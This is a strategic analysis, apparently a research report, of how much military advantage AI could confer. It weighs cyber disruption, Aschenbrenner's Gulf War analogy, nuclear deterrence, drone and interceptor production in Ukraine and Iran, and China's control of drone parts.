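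An AI holder might achieve more with cyberattacks than Russia did in Ukraine. Bateman blamed Russia's poor results largely on a shortage of cyber capacity, weak institutions and an exceptional defence by Ukraine and its partners. Of these, AI would most directly ease the shortage, because a state could run many copies of a model instead of training more hackers. But more attacks would not necessarily make the damage last longer, and defenders could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

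### Disruption helps forces that can exploit it

The United States has combined cyberattacks with physical force more successfully than Russia has. President Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas during the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, US Cyber Command and Space Command acted first, disrupting Iranian communications and sensors. General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said this left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", The Record reported.

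His claim was too strong, because by the time he made it on 2 March, Iran had already aimed hundreds of drones at the United Arab Emirates. American forces had also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*, so it is hard to tell how much of Iran's confusion came from software rather than bombs.

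Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, argues that cyber operations increasingly shape the early phases of a war. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, written in the first days of the war with Iran, points to a similar pattern in Venezuela and Ukraine, where cyberattacks mattered most at the start. Cyber operations helped in the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but it still took precision strikes on his compound. Israel combined a human source's report of his location with its existing access to Iranian traffic cameras, and disruption of nearby mobile phone towers kept warnings from reaching his guards.

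The Shahed figures from Ukraine help illustrate the value of a brief disruption. Suppose a cyberattack reduces the share of drones that defenders shoot down from 80% to 40% for one night. An attacker that launches 100 drones gets 60 through instead of 20, one that launches 10 gets six through instead of two, and one without any drones gains nothing. The advantage ends once the defenders restore their network. In this example, cyber power multiplies existing force, as in the multiplying model, but cannot replace it.

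### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument that AI research could produce overwhelming weapons. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a country with a lead of one to three years could then have as large an advantage over its rivals as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

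In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

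If a century of technological progress took ten years, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of progress at the normal pace. A lead of two to three years would therefore equal 20 to 30 years of progress, matching the gap in the Gulf War, but a three-month lead would equal only about two and a half. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

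His comparison leaves out how much the coalition had already built. The United States had spent years turning its designs into large numbers of aircraft, tanks and guided weapons, and the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. So although the Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can defeat a larger army, it gives little support to the idea that a few of them would be enough.

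Aschenbrenner also thinks large numbers of weapons would be needed. He imagines robot armies, billions of drones and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Most of his forecast therefore depends on the industrial explosion described in the fourth view. The main exceptions are superhuman hacking, which he thinks might shut down older militaries, and inventions that nobody can yet describe.

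### New weapons still need factories and replacements

As Lavelle argues, somebody still has to test and produce whatever AI designs. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would require factories, new production methods and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He suggests that the most important military gains from AGI may go to whoever uses it to make their arms industry far more efficient.

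Opponents would also adapt. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that both sides in Ukraine have responded to drones with jammers and nets. He expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. The country using the weapon would then need constant replacements, and production speed would limit what it could achieve.

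In the Gulf War, the coalition destroyed nearly 100 tanks for each one it lost. If a new weapon could destroy 100 small drones before the enemy destroyed it, destroying the 7.3 million small drones expected from Russia in 2026 would still take 73,000 of these weapons. Attacking drone crews and factories would make more sense, but there are many of those too.

### Why nuclear weapons limit an AI advantage

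Aschenbrenner also predicts that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones might sabotage nuclear forces, and improved missile defences might stop whatever survived. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

Fearon considers this very unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time, using a huge amount of equipment that nobody could test in realistic conditions. Suppose there are 50 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 50 is:

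0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives, and one might be enough to destroy a city. Raising the attacker's chance of success against each launcher to 99.9 per cent would cut that risk to about 5 per cent. But without a realistic test, the attacker could not know which figure was right.

The defender can use decoys to make its weapons harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it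 fears American missile defences.

Aschenbrenner and Fearon also disagree about how to reason about an intelligence that nobody has seen. Aschenbrenner thinks it could invent new technologies, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon replies that planning becomes pointless if people can credit a superintelligence with any ability they like, so he looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. For example, if a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the route before the order goes out. Fearon's approach cannot rule out a surprising invention, but it gives good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make a disarming strike reliable.

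Nuclear weapons are the best example of a few advanced weapons making up for a lack of mass production. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population, yet Fearon judges that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. They deter attackers and threaten severe punishment, but they have not enabled North Korea to conquer anyone.

This limit on AI-based power is far from complete. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do may not risk using them over minor interests. Fearon accepts that a one-sided lead in AI hacking could greatly help conventional forces, at least briefly. AGI might also weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners improved them. Miles Brundage warns in another chapter that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent, so even an exaggerated claim about AI could start a war.

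### Who gains from cyberattacks and new weapons

Cyberattack does the most to increase the number of actors capable of punishment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got about as far in the 32-step simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. Each attempt cost an estimated $46. Sperisen and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI agents let novices carry out offensive cyber operations.

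A cyberattack can also reach targets that cheap drones cannot. According to Williams, Handala, a hacking group linked to the Iranian government, claimed in early 2026 to have disrupted the network of Stryker, an American medical device company with 56,000 employees. Iran did not need a long-range missile for this. But the harm was much less than a sustained bombing campaign could cause, and even years of missile attacks on its power stations have not stopped Ukraine from fighting.

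Holders of downloaded models would also face defenders who had been using better models for months. AISI put this head start at 6–10 months for most of 2025, though it is shrinking. Weaker states and armed groups would therefore probably do best against companies and public services that are slow to fix known weaknesses, and worst against well-protected military networks.

Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups obtain biological or chemical weapons than about it enabling a disarming strike. These groups could kill many people without a large arms industry, although making and delivering the weapons at scale would still be difficult. More groups would be able to carry out mass terror, but the weapons would not enable them to stop an army or hold territory.

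The gain is smaller for denial, because a country under attack would still need drones, mines or artillery to stop the invading troops. It could use AI to protect its own networks and interrupt the invader's communications, and Torres-Soriano found that cyber defence contributed significantly to Ukraine's survival.

The number of countries able to defeat a major power would hardly grow. A short disruption is most valuable to a country with enough aircraft, missiles and troops to exploit it at once, which favours the United States and China. If superintelligence did produce a lead like the one in the Gulf War, the country that gained it would still have to mass-produce the weapons and face its rivals' nuclear forces.

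## How much output does decisive force require?

The five views differ first on how many weapons it takes to decide a war. If a few thousand well-guided drones are enough, most AI holders could make or buy them. Far fewer could supply a war that takes millions of drones a year, along with shells, missiles and interceptors. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer the best evidence so far, although many of the figures come from governments that are fighting.

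### How fast the war in Ukraine uses up weapons

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's General Staff, said in October 2025 that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day (DroneXL, 2025). In Censor.NET's *Drone war* he gave a range of 7,000 to 9,000, counting strike, reconnaissance and logistics drones. At 9,000 a day, Ukraine would use about 3.3 million a year, most of what it made in 2025. But reconnaissance and logistics drones can fly many times, so Ukraine loses fewer drones than it launches.

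The pace has since risen to nearly 357,000 drone missions in April 2026, or about 11,900 a day, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). Ukrainian units would probably use more drones if they had them. OSW estimated in October 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

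Ukrainian intelligence expects Russia to make 7.3 million small drones in 2026. According to Syrskyi, these are all FPV drones, and Russia also plans to make 7.8 million warheads for drones of all types. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) gives the increase over 2025 as 3 million, so Russia would have made a little over 4 million in 2025.

Russia's 2026 plan amounts to 20,000 drones a day, about twice as many as Ukraine sees in use. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 9,018 Russian kamikaze drones in one day in mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Over the past 24 hours, 135 battles took place* (2026). The number exceeded 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola's *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026). Russia may have missed its target, or many of its drones may be in storage, in training units or broken before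 launch. Ukraine could also be failing to count some of the drones Russia launches.

Both countries use far fewer long-range weapons. United24, a Ukrainian government fundraising initiative, counted more than 100,000 Russian drones, or about 274 a day, along with 60,000 glide bombs and 2,400 missiles in 2025 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Ukraine's long-range launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to more than 7,000 in March 2026, or about 226 a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026). The figures for Ukraine rely partly on Russian defence ministry reports, which may be inaccurate.

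Shell use is harder to measure. CSIS's *Industrial Roadblocks* (2025) says that both armies have used shells, drones and guided weapons much faster than was forecast in peacetime. North Korea has supplied Russia with millions of rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles. On the November day when Russia used 9,018 kamikaze drones, it also carried out 2,284 shelling attacks, each possibly involving many shells. Drones have not replaced artillery, so a country that can make only drones would lack part of what this war requires.

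### What millions of drones have achieved

Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones struck more than 2 million targets between January and 17 November 2026 and killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers (UA.News, *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck*, 2026). Monthly strikes rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Ukrainian specialists check each recorded strike, but nobody outside the government has confirmed the totals.

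These strikes have helped Ukraine achieve denial on the ground. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said that Ukrainian forces could watch and strike almost anything within about 20 miles of the front, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn*. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had "achieved literally nothing" in its spring offensive. Yet Russia was still attacking in November, when the General Staff counted 205 battles in one day.

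Such heavy losses have not broken the Russian army partly because Russia replaces many of the soldiers it loses. An army of 700,000 that loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits 30,000 shrinks by 5,000 a month, so it would take almost six years to lose half its strength. If its opponent doubled those losses to 70,000 a month, the army would shrink by 40,000 a month, eight times as fast, and halve in under nine months.

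The output needed for decisive force therefore depends partly on how close losses already are to recruitment. If they are close, a moderate increase in drones or accuracy could have a large effect. Syrskyi said in May that, for five months in a row, Ukrainian drones had put more Russian soldiers out of action than Russia had mobilised. Russia's continued attacks suggest that losses exceed recruitment only slightly, that many wounded soldiers return or that his figures are too high.

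The losing side would also adapt before it collapsed. Syrskyi reported that Russia was urgently deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian drones. Russia could also recruit more people or stop attacking.

CSIS argues in *Industrial Roadblocks* that the ability to produce in quantity matters more than innovation, and that countries with stronger industrial bases and closer allies will prevail. The war in Ukraine suggests that industrial capacity and foreign support have helped both sides keep fighting. It is weaker evidence that they decide who wins, because each side has made millions of drones a year, with help from foreign suppliers, and neither has won.

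### What 13,000 strikes achieved in Iran

The United States had a much larger advantage over Iran than Russia has over Ukraine. It struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships and submarines, and about 1,100 JASSMs, stealthy cruise missiles launched from aircraft. These long-range missiles can account for only about a sixth of the targets struck.

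Once the attackers had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences, they relied more on short-range weapons. A bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while a JASSM, a long-range missile that carries about the same weight, costs $2.6 million. A country can therefore strike thousands of targets cheaply, but only if it has the aircraft and expensive missiles to destroy air defences first.

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent. That would still have left about 85 drone and 12 missile launches a day.

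Secretary of State Marco Rubio had given the war four aims: destroying Iran's air force, navy, and missile and drone factories, and severely reducing its ability to launch missiles. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* judged in October 2026 that the campaign had achieved much of this, including destroying the navy. But it called the overall record mixed, partly because 21 American service members had died and the United States had used up missiles it might need elsewhere.

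Other assessments differ more sharply. Steckler sees no strategic success in the strikes and compares them with the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress. In July, Shuker and Milburn wrote in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. In November, Schmitt argued in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war.

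By contrast, the Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argues that Iran is losing in the long run. It advises the United States and its allies to consolidate their gains because they cannot win a final victory.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to judge the war by the damage to Iran's forces or by the political result. By the first standard the campaign did well, but it did not disarm Iran. Iran dug out missiles that American attacks had trapped underground and began making new ones from stored parts, according to Mint's *The US is burning through its supply of interceptors*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In July an Iranian missile attack killed three American service members in Jordan.

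More bombs might not have changed the result. CSIS judged at the ceasefire in April that the United States had enough munitions to continue the war under any plausible scenario. Defeating China or Russia would probably be harder, because both are much stronger than Iran was.

### The defence ran short before the attack did

Interceptors were much scarcer than bombs. The United States began the war with almost 2,800 Patriot and THAAD interceptors and had about 1,100 left by the end of July, according to CSIS estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Both can stop ballistic missiles.

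The size of the stocks is secret, and estimates of how much has been used differ. CSIS estimated that the United States had used almost two-thirds of its Patriots and almost 40 per cent of its THAADs. CNN reported that it had used about half of its Patriots and nearly 80 per cent of its THAADs, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026).

Officials told the Wall Street Journal that American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriots by mid-July, according to Yeni Şafak's *US expends 70+ interceptors in single Iranian strike on Jordan*. Lockheed Martin would need about 2.7 years to build that many at its 2025 rate of 620 a year. Roughly half of each year's output goes to other countries, so replacement takes longer. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk stocks will each take at least three years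 to recover.

The Pentagon's inspector general found "strategic inventory shortfalls", although the Pentagon calls reports of depletion "completely false". An attack on a base in Jordan in late summer helps explain the shortfalls. Iran fired about 20 ballistic missiles, and American forces responded with 60 to 70 Patriot interceptors and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors. The Patriots alone took more than a month to make, and some Iranian warheads still hit aircraft at the base.

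Even so, Iran had not stopped the United States from fighting. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judged in July that Iranian attacks had damaged bases and killed people without reducing American and allied operations. Iran could punish the United States but could not deny it the use of Iranian airspace.

### What it costs to stop 100 drones

A country that cannot afford enough interceptors may be unable to defend itself even if its AI finds every incoming drone. The attack by 100 Shaheds described earlier cost $3.5 million. Russia originally paid Iran $200,000 for each drone, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), so the same attack would have cost $20 million at that price. Much of the attacker's price advantage came from making the drones in its own factory.

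The defender's cost depends heavily on which interceptor it uses. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 for a Ukrainian interceptor drone and reports President Zelensky's estimate that Ukraine would need 2,000 to 3,000 of them to counter 1,000 Russian drones. The table assumes that every missile hits. The air-to-air missile in the table is the AMRAAM, which American fighters carry. The Patriot price comes from Small Wars Journal.

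| Interceptor | Price of each | Number used | Cost of stopping 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | 200–300 | $0.6–1.5 million |
| Air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 100 | $103 million |
| Patriot | $3.9 million | 100 | $390 million |

A defender who uses Patriots against 100 drones spends about 111 times as much as the attacker and uses up nearly two months of Patriot production. Russia's factory at Alabuga can replace the drones in less than a day. With interceptor drones, the defender spends less than half as much as the attacker, and perhaps as little as a sixth.

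American forces have rarely used Patriots against cheap drones, according to CSIS. They and their Gulf allies have used helicopters, guns and air-to-air missiles instead, because they did not have enough cheap interceptors. CSIS considers firing a million-dollar missile better than letting a drone through, but not a long-term solution. The table leaves out the cost of radars and crews and the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed.

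Cheap interceptors may also become less effective as attack drones get faster. Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones and decoys in the last full week of November 2026, and Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent of them, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the slower types but only 77.4 per cent of the 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds. The jet-powered drones made up about 60 per cent of the launches and nearly 80 per cent of the drones that got through. Russia accepts heavy losses because it wants to wear down Ukraine's air defences, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*.

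### How AI guidance changes the number needed

The CSIS estimate that Steckler cites, published in March 2025, is the clearest guide to what AI can save. If 70–80 per cent of drones reach their target instead of 10–20 per cent, an army needs far fewer of them for each arrival:

drones per arrival = 1 / share that arrive

| Guidance | Share that arrive | Drones per arrival | Drones for 1,000 arrivals |
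|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, low estimate | 10% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Without AI, high estimate | 20% | 5 | 5,000 |
| With AI, low estimate | 70% | 1.43 | 1,430 |
| With AI, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | 1,250 |

AI guidance would cut the number of drones an army needs by a factor of 3.5 if it raised the share that reach their targets from 20 to 70 per cent, and by a factor of eight if it raised the share from 10 to 80 per cent, the widest gap in the estimates. If none of Russia's planned 7.3 million drones had AI guidance, an opponent whose drones all had it could get as many to their targets with about 0.9 million to 2.1 million. On these figures, better software could make up for a very large gap in production.

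The saving in money is smaller. If a drone costs $400 and the guidance module adds $300, the cost of each drone that arrives falls from $2,000–4,000 to about $875–1,000, a factor of 2 to 4.6. The army would also have to obtain a processor for every drone.

Drones that reach a target do not always destroy it, especially while AI-assisted strikes remain imprecise. Suppose that 80 per cent of the drones that arrive without AI damage their target, but only 50 per cent of those that arrive with it. AI would then raise the share of launched drones that do damage from 8–16 per cent to 35–40 per cent, and the saving in drones would fall to a factor of between about 2.2 and five. These damage rates are invented, but they show why counting arrivals can exaggerate the benefit of AI.

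The figure also depends on the enemy's defences. AI guidance helps more against jamming than against nets, smoke and decoys, and an enemy facing better-guided drones has more reason to use those three. The advantage shrinks further if both armies have similar software. Investigators have already found Nvidia's Jetson processors, which can run AI on a small device, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

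Ukraine's 357,000 missions in April produced about 160,700 verified strikes, or one for every 2.2 missions. This seems closer to the rate with AI than the rate without it, but it is only a rough check because some missions were probably for reconnaissance or supply, and a large bomber drone can hit several targets in one flight.

### What denial, punishment and defeat seem to require

Denial against an army as large as Russia's seems to require roughly 3 to 4 million drone missions a year, as well as artillery and soldiers to hold the ground. A country facing a smaller invader would need fewer missions. But a country in Iran's position, facing an air force, would need effective air defences or another way to keep enemy aircraft from operating.

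To punish each other, Russia and Ukraine each launch roughly 80,000 to 100,000 long-range drones a year. At $35,000 each, 100,000 drones would cost $3.5 billion, though the real cost is lower because some are decoys. Many middle-sized countries could afford that if they had a factory or a willing supplier. Iran drained American interceptor stocks with far fewer launches, partly because it also fired ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors cannot stop. But these attacks have not forced Russia, Ukraine or the United States to give in.

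Neither war shows how much output it would take to defeat a major power. Several million drones a year have not been enough to win against an opponent that makes a similar number, and 13,000 air strikes did not fully disarm a much weaker country. Winning may depend less on total output than on destroying people and equipment faster than the opponent can replace them. Even then, a nuclear-armed opponent could retaliate. Cheap drones alone seem unlikely to be enough, since the American campaign also needed aircraft, long-range missiles and control of the air.

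Researchers could get better evidence on AI by comparing guided and unguided drones on the same part of the front, under the same jamming, and counting destroyed targets instead of arrivals. To learn how much quantity matters, they would need several months in which one army had far more working drones than the other. Russia and Ukraine both increased production sharply in 2026, so researchers can learn little from their totals about the effect of a large advantage.

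A renewed war with Iran would be a harder test of punishment. In *Munition Inventories*, Park (2026) wrote in November that some American munition stocks were critically short as President Trump considered resuming the fighting. If interceptors ran low and Iranian missiles began to close American bases, even a superpower's operations would be vulnerable to a fairly small missile industry.

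## Can the parts be bought when it matters?

Cheap drones help a country only while it can keep buying motors, batteries and chips for them, and most of the sellers are Chinese. The first and second views differ on how far a country could rely on those sellers during a war.

### What China supplies for a small drone

China dominates the supply of some parts far more than others. The figures in the table come from CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, the Snake Island Institute, and Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for RUSI. World shares for motors and chips are uncertain, partly because many chip makers do not disclose where they make each product.

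| Part | China's position | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | More than 90% of world production | Japanese and Western magnets, at up to ten times the price |
| Motors | Nearly all FPV motors until recently | Ukrainian and Australian motors, in much smaller numbers |
| Battery cells | 85% of world capacity for electric-car batteries | South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese cells, at similar prices |
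| Flight-control chips | Many cheap power chips and the standard video-display chip | Western and Japanese chips, often at two to four times the price |
| Thermal cameras | About 90% of those sold in Ukraine | Ukrainian cameras, often with Chinese lenses and sensors |
| AI processors | A cheap board called the Orange Pi | Nvidia's more powerful boards |

Magnets are the hardest of these parts to replace. A drone motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against permanent magnets, which need to be strong and light. Neodymium magnets are both, while ferrite magnets are cheap but too weak for a small drone. A magnet factory outside China may not solve the problem, because China also does nearly 90 per cent of the world's refining of rare earths, including neodymium.

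However, drones need relatively few magnets. Tollast and Michael Dewhirst, a drone expert, estimate that all the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced plans to buy would need about 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 300,000 tonnes China made in 2024, but nearly 30 per cent of what Europe expected to make in 2025. A government at war could take magnets from carmakers, so a shortage would probably reduce car production before it stopped drone production.

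Some very cheap chips could cause more trouble. Most FPV drones use the AT7456E, which displays speed, altitude and battery level over the pilot's video, and only China produces it. Other chips could do the same job, but they cost much more and are harder to fit into the design. Tollast found that a flight controller and speed controller that meet American rules against Chinese parts cost about $180 together, compared with $70 for a popular Chinese pair.

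A chip sold by a European company may still be made in China. STMicroelectronics makes the processors in many flight controllers that meet the American rules, and it has expanded production in China to keep costs down. In a 2024 survey of 200 companies that make circuit boards in the United States, 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants.

Battery cells are easier to replace. South Korea and Japan have three of the world's five largest cell makers, and Ukrainian companies already build drone batteries from Samsung cells.

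### How China cut off Skydio's batteries

Skydio, the largest American drone maker, had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still relied on a single Chinese company for batteries. On 11 October 2024 the Chinese government cut off that supply, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, links the sanctions to Skydio's sales of drones to Taiwan.

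Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries but still rationed them to one per drone, and did not expect new suppliers to be ready until the following spring. Ukraine had asked for thousands of Skydio's X10 drones, so the sanctions also threatened the supply of drones to a country at war.

The company survived, and the American military still buys its drones. But losing the supply of one part for six months could do serious damage in a short war. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 drones a month, has enough batteries for two months and needs six months to find a new supplier. It would lose four months of production, or 4,000 drones.

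By December 2024 the problem had spread beyond Skydio. Portfolio's *Kulcsfontosságú alkatrészeket tart vissza Kína, Ukrajna issza meg a levét* (2024) reported that Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers were limiting or stopping deliveries to American and European companies.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Magnet shipments in May were about 75 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to a Fox News opinion article that promotes a rival type of magnet, and later partly recovered. The Snake Island Institute also describes shortages. Some defence companies were offered samarium, one of the seven, at 60 times its normal price, and carmakers slowed production.

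China announced much broader controls in October 2025. They covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. China suspended them a month later, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

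The truce did not remove the April licensing rules. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China also still bans exports to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

Licences alone can restrict supply severely. Yttrium, another of the seven, protects turbine blades in aircraft engines. It recently cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. Japan received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier.

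The controls also make it harder for other countries to build their own magnet industries. In December 2025, Deaux reported in *U.S. rare earth buyers still see China curbs despite Trump deal* that American companies could again buy finished Chinese magnets but not the materials to make their own. The head of Noveon, an American magnet maker, said that factories outside China could produce 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year but could not get nearly enough rare earths to do so.

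### What Ukraine still buys from China

Ukraine's drone makers have worked under Chinese restrictions since 2023. The broadest round began in September 2024 and covered flight controllers, motors, radio modules and cameras. In the Snake Island Institute's survey of 30 manufacturers, 40 per cent reported delays in deliveries from China, and the price of some parts had tripled. The restrictions made drones more expensive and perhaps slowed growth, but Ukraine's drone output still rose by about 80 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

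Ukraine partly got around the restrictions by finding other suppliers. By value, China's share of Ukraine's drone part imports fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. Most of the rest came from the European Union.

These figures probably exaggerate the change, because Ukrainian companies also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. All but one of the 30 manufacturers still imported some parts from China. The head of Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said buying through a third country added only 1–2 per cent to the price, though deliveries took longer.

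Ukrainian companies have also begun to make more parts themselves. Motor-G started mass-producing motors in December 2024 and now makes nearly 100,000 a month, probably more than any other drone-motor factory in Europe. That is enough for about 25,000 four-motor drones, or about 6 per cent of Ukraine's target of 400,000 FPV drones a month. All of Motor-G's magnets still depend on Chinese rare earths.

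Ukraine's circuit boards have a similar weakness. Ukrainian workers solder on the chips, but Chinese factories make most of the bare boards. Ukraine has replaced many finished Chinese parts with its own, but it still needs Chinese materials and smaller components to make them.

Ukraine's tax rules have slowed its move away from Chinese parts. The 2023 tax exemption for imported parts did not cover materials such as magnets, so importing a Chinese motor could be cheaper than making one in Ukraine. According to Kyiv Post, mass production of drones without any Chinese parts is unlikely in the near future, because Chinese parts are much cheaper and China dominates the supply of key materials.

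### Chinese and American parts in Russian drones

Russia depends on Chinese parts too. UNIAN reports that a Ukrainian unit took apart a Russian FPV drone and found batteries, motors and a main chip that Chinese companies had at least partly made. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes Russia could not keep producing Shahed-type drones at its current rate without Chinese parts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*. Analysts think Iran is probably as dependent on China as Russia and Ukraine are, though the extent of its reliance is less clear.

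Russian companies have more money than Ukrainian ones to secure these parts. The founder of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian company, was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory itself. Other Russian buyers have moved Chinese production lines to Russia, which makes a future cut-off less damaging to them.

For AI processors, the dependence is reversed. Ukraine can get them from American companies such as Auterion, which makes AI flight controllers in Texas and Kyiv. Russia has to get around American export controls, and the Nvidia boards found in its drones suggest that it can. Shipments of these boards are hard to stop because the boards are small and have many civilian uses. If each weighed 200 grams, 10,000 of them would weigh only two tonnes.

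An older study of three Russian drone models found that 69 per cent of 174 foreign parts came from American companies, according to B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US*. China was the main supplier, so American designs seem to have reached Russia largely through Chinese sellers. The study suggests that export controls often fail to stop small electronic parts, though it was not about AI processors in particular. Even if the United States could keep every Nvidia board out of Russia, Russia could use the Orange Pi, which Tollast says has already appeared in some of its FPV drones.

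### How completely China could stop the trade

China's restrictions on drone parts have so far fallen well short of a full embargo. New rules that took effect on 18 November 2026 require export licences for certain autopilots, radio equipment and engines. According to El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026), they cover only electric motors of at least 48 volts and 3 kilowatts. Four 3-kilowatt motors at full power would empty the 250-watt-hour battery of Feldmann and Keselman's simple FPV drone in 75 seconds, so the rules mainly affect larger drones.

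The Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* reported that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, welcomed the new rules as a start. But he said they left out navigation modules, anti-jamming antennas and other parts that Ukraine had found in Russian drones.

A full embargo would be hard to enforce. China would have to stop its own companies and foreign buyers from reselling parts that hobbyists, farmers and film crews also use. The Snake Island Institute cites a Reuters investigation which found that Chinese drone engines had reached Russia labelled as "cooling units".

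*Stockpiles* would work best for magnets, which keep for years and take up little space. The 576 tonnes that Ukraine and NATO would need for a year would fit in about 25 lorries. Chips are also easy to store, but drone designs change so quickly that stored chips may not suit next year's models. Batteries lose capacity with age.

Replacing Chinese parts with Western ones would mostly make drones more expensive. The Chinese parts cost about a third as much, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026). If every part of a $400 drone tripled in price, the drone would cost $1,200, and $400 million would buy about 330,000 drones instead of a million.

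Better AI could make up for much of this. With AI guidance at the price and accuracy assumed earlier, $1,200 drones would cost about $1,900–2,100 for each one that reached its target, which is about the same as or less than the equivalent figure for $400 drones without AI. But an enemy with the same AI and access to Chinese parts would pay less than half as much.

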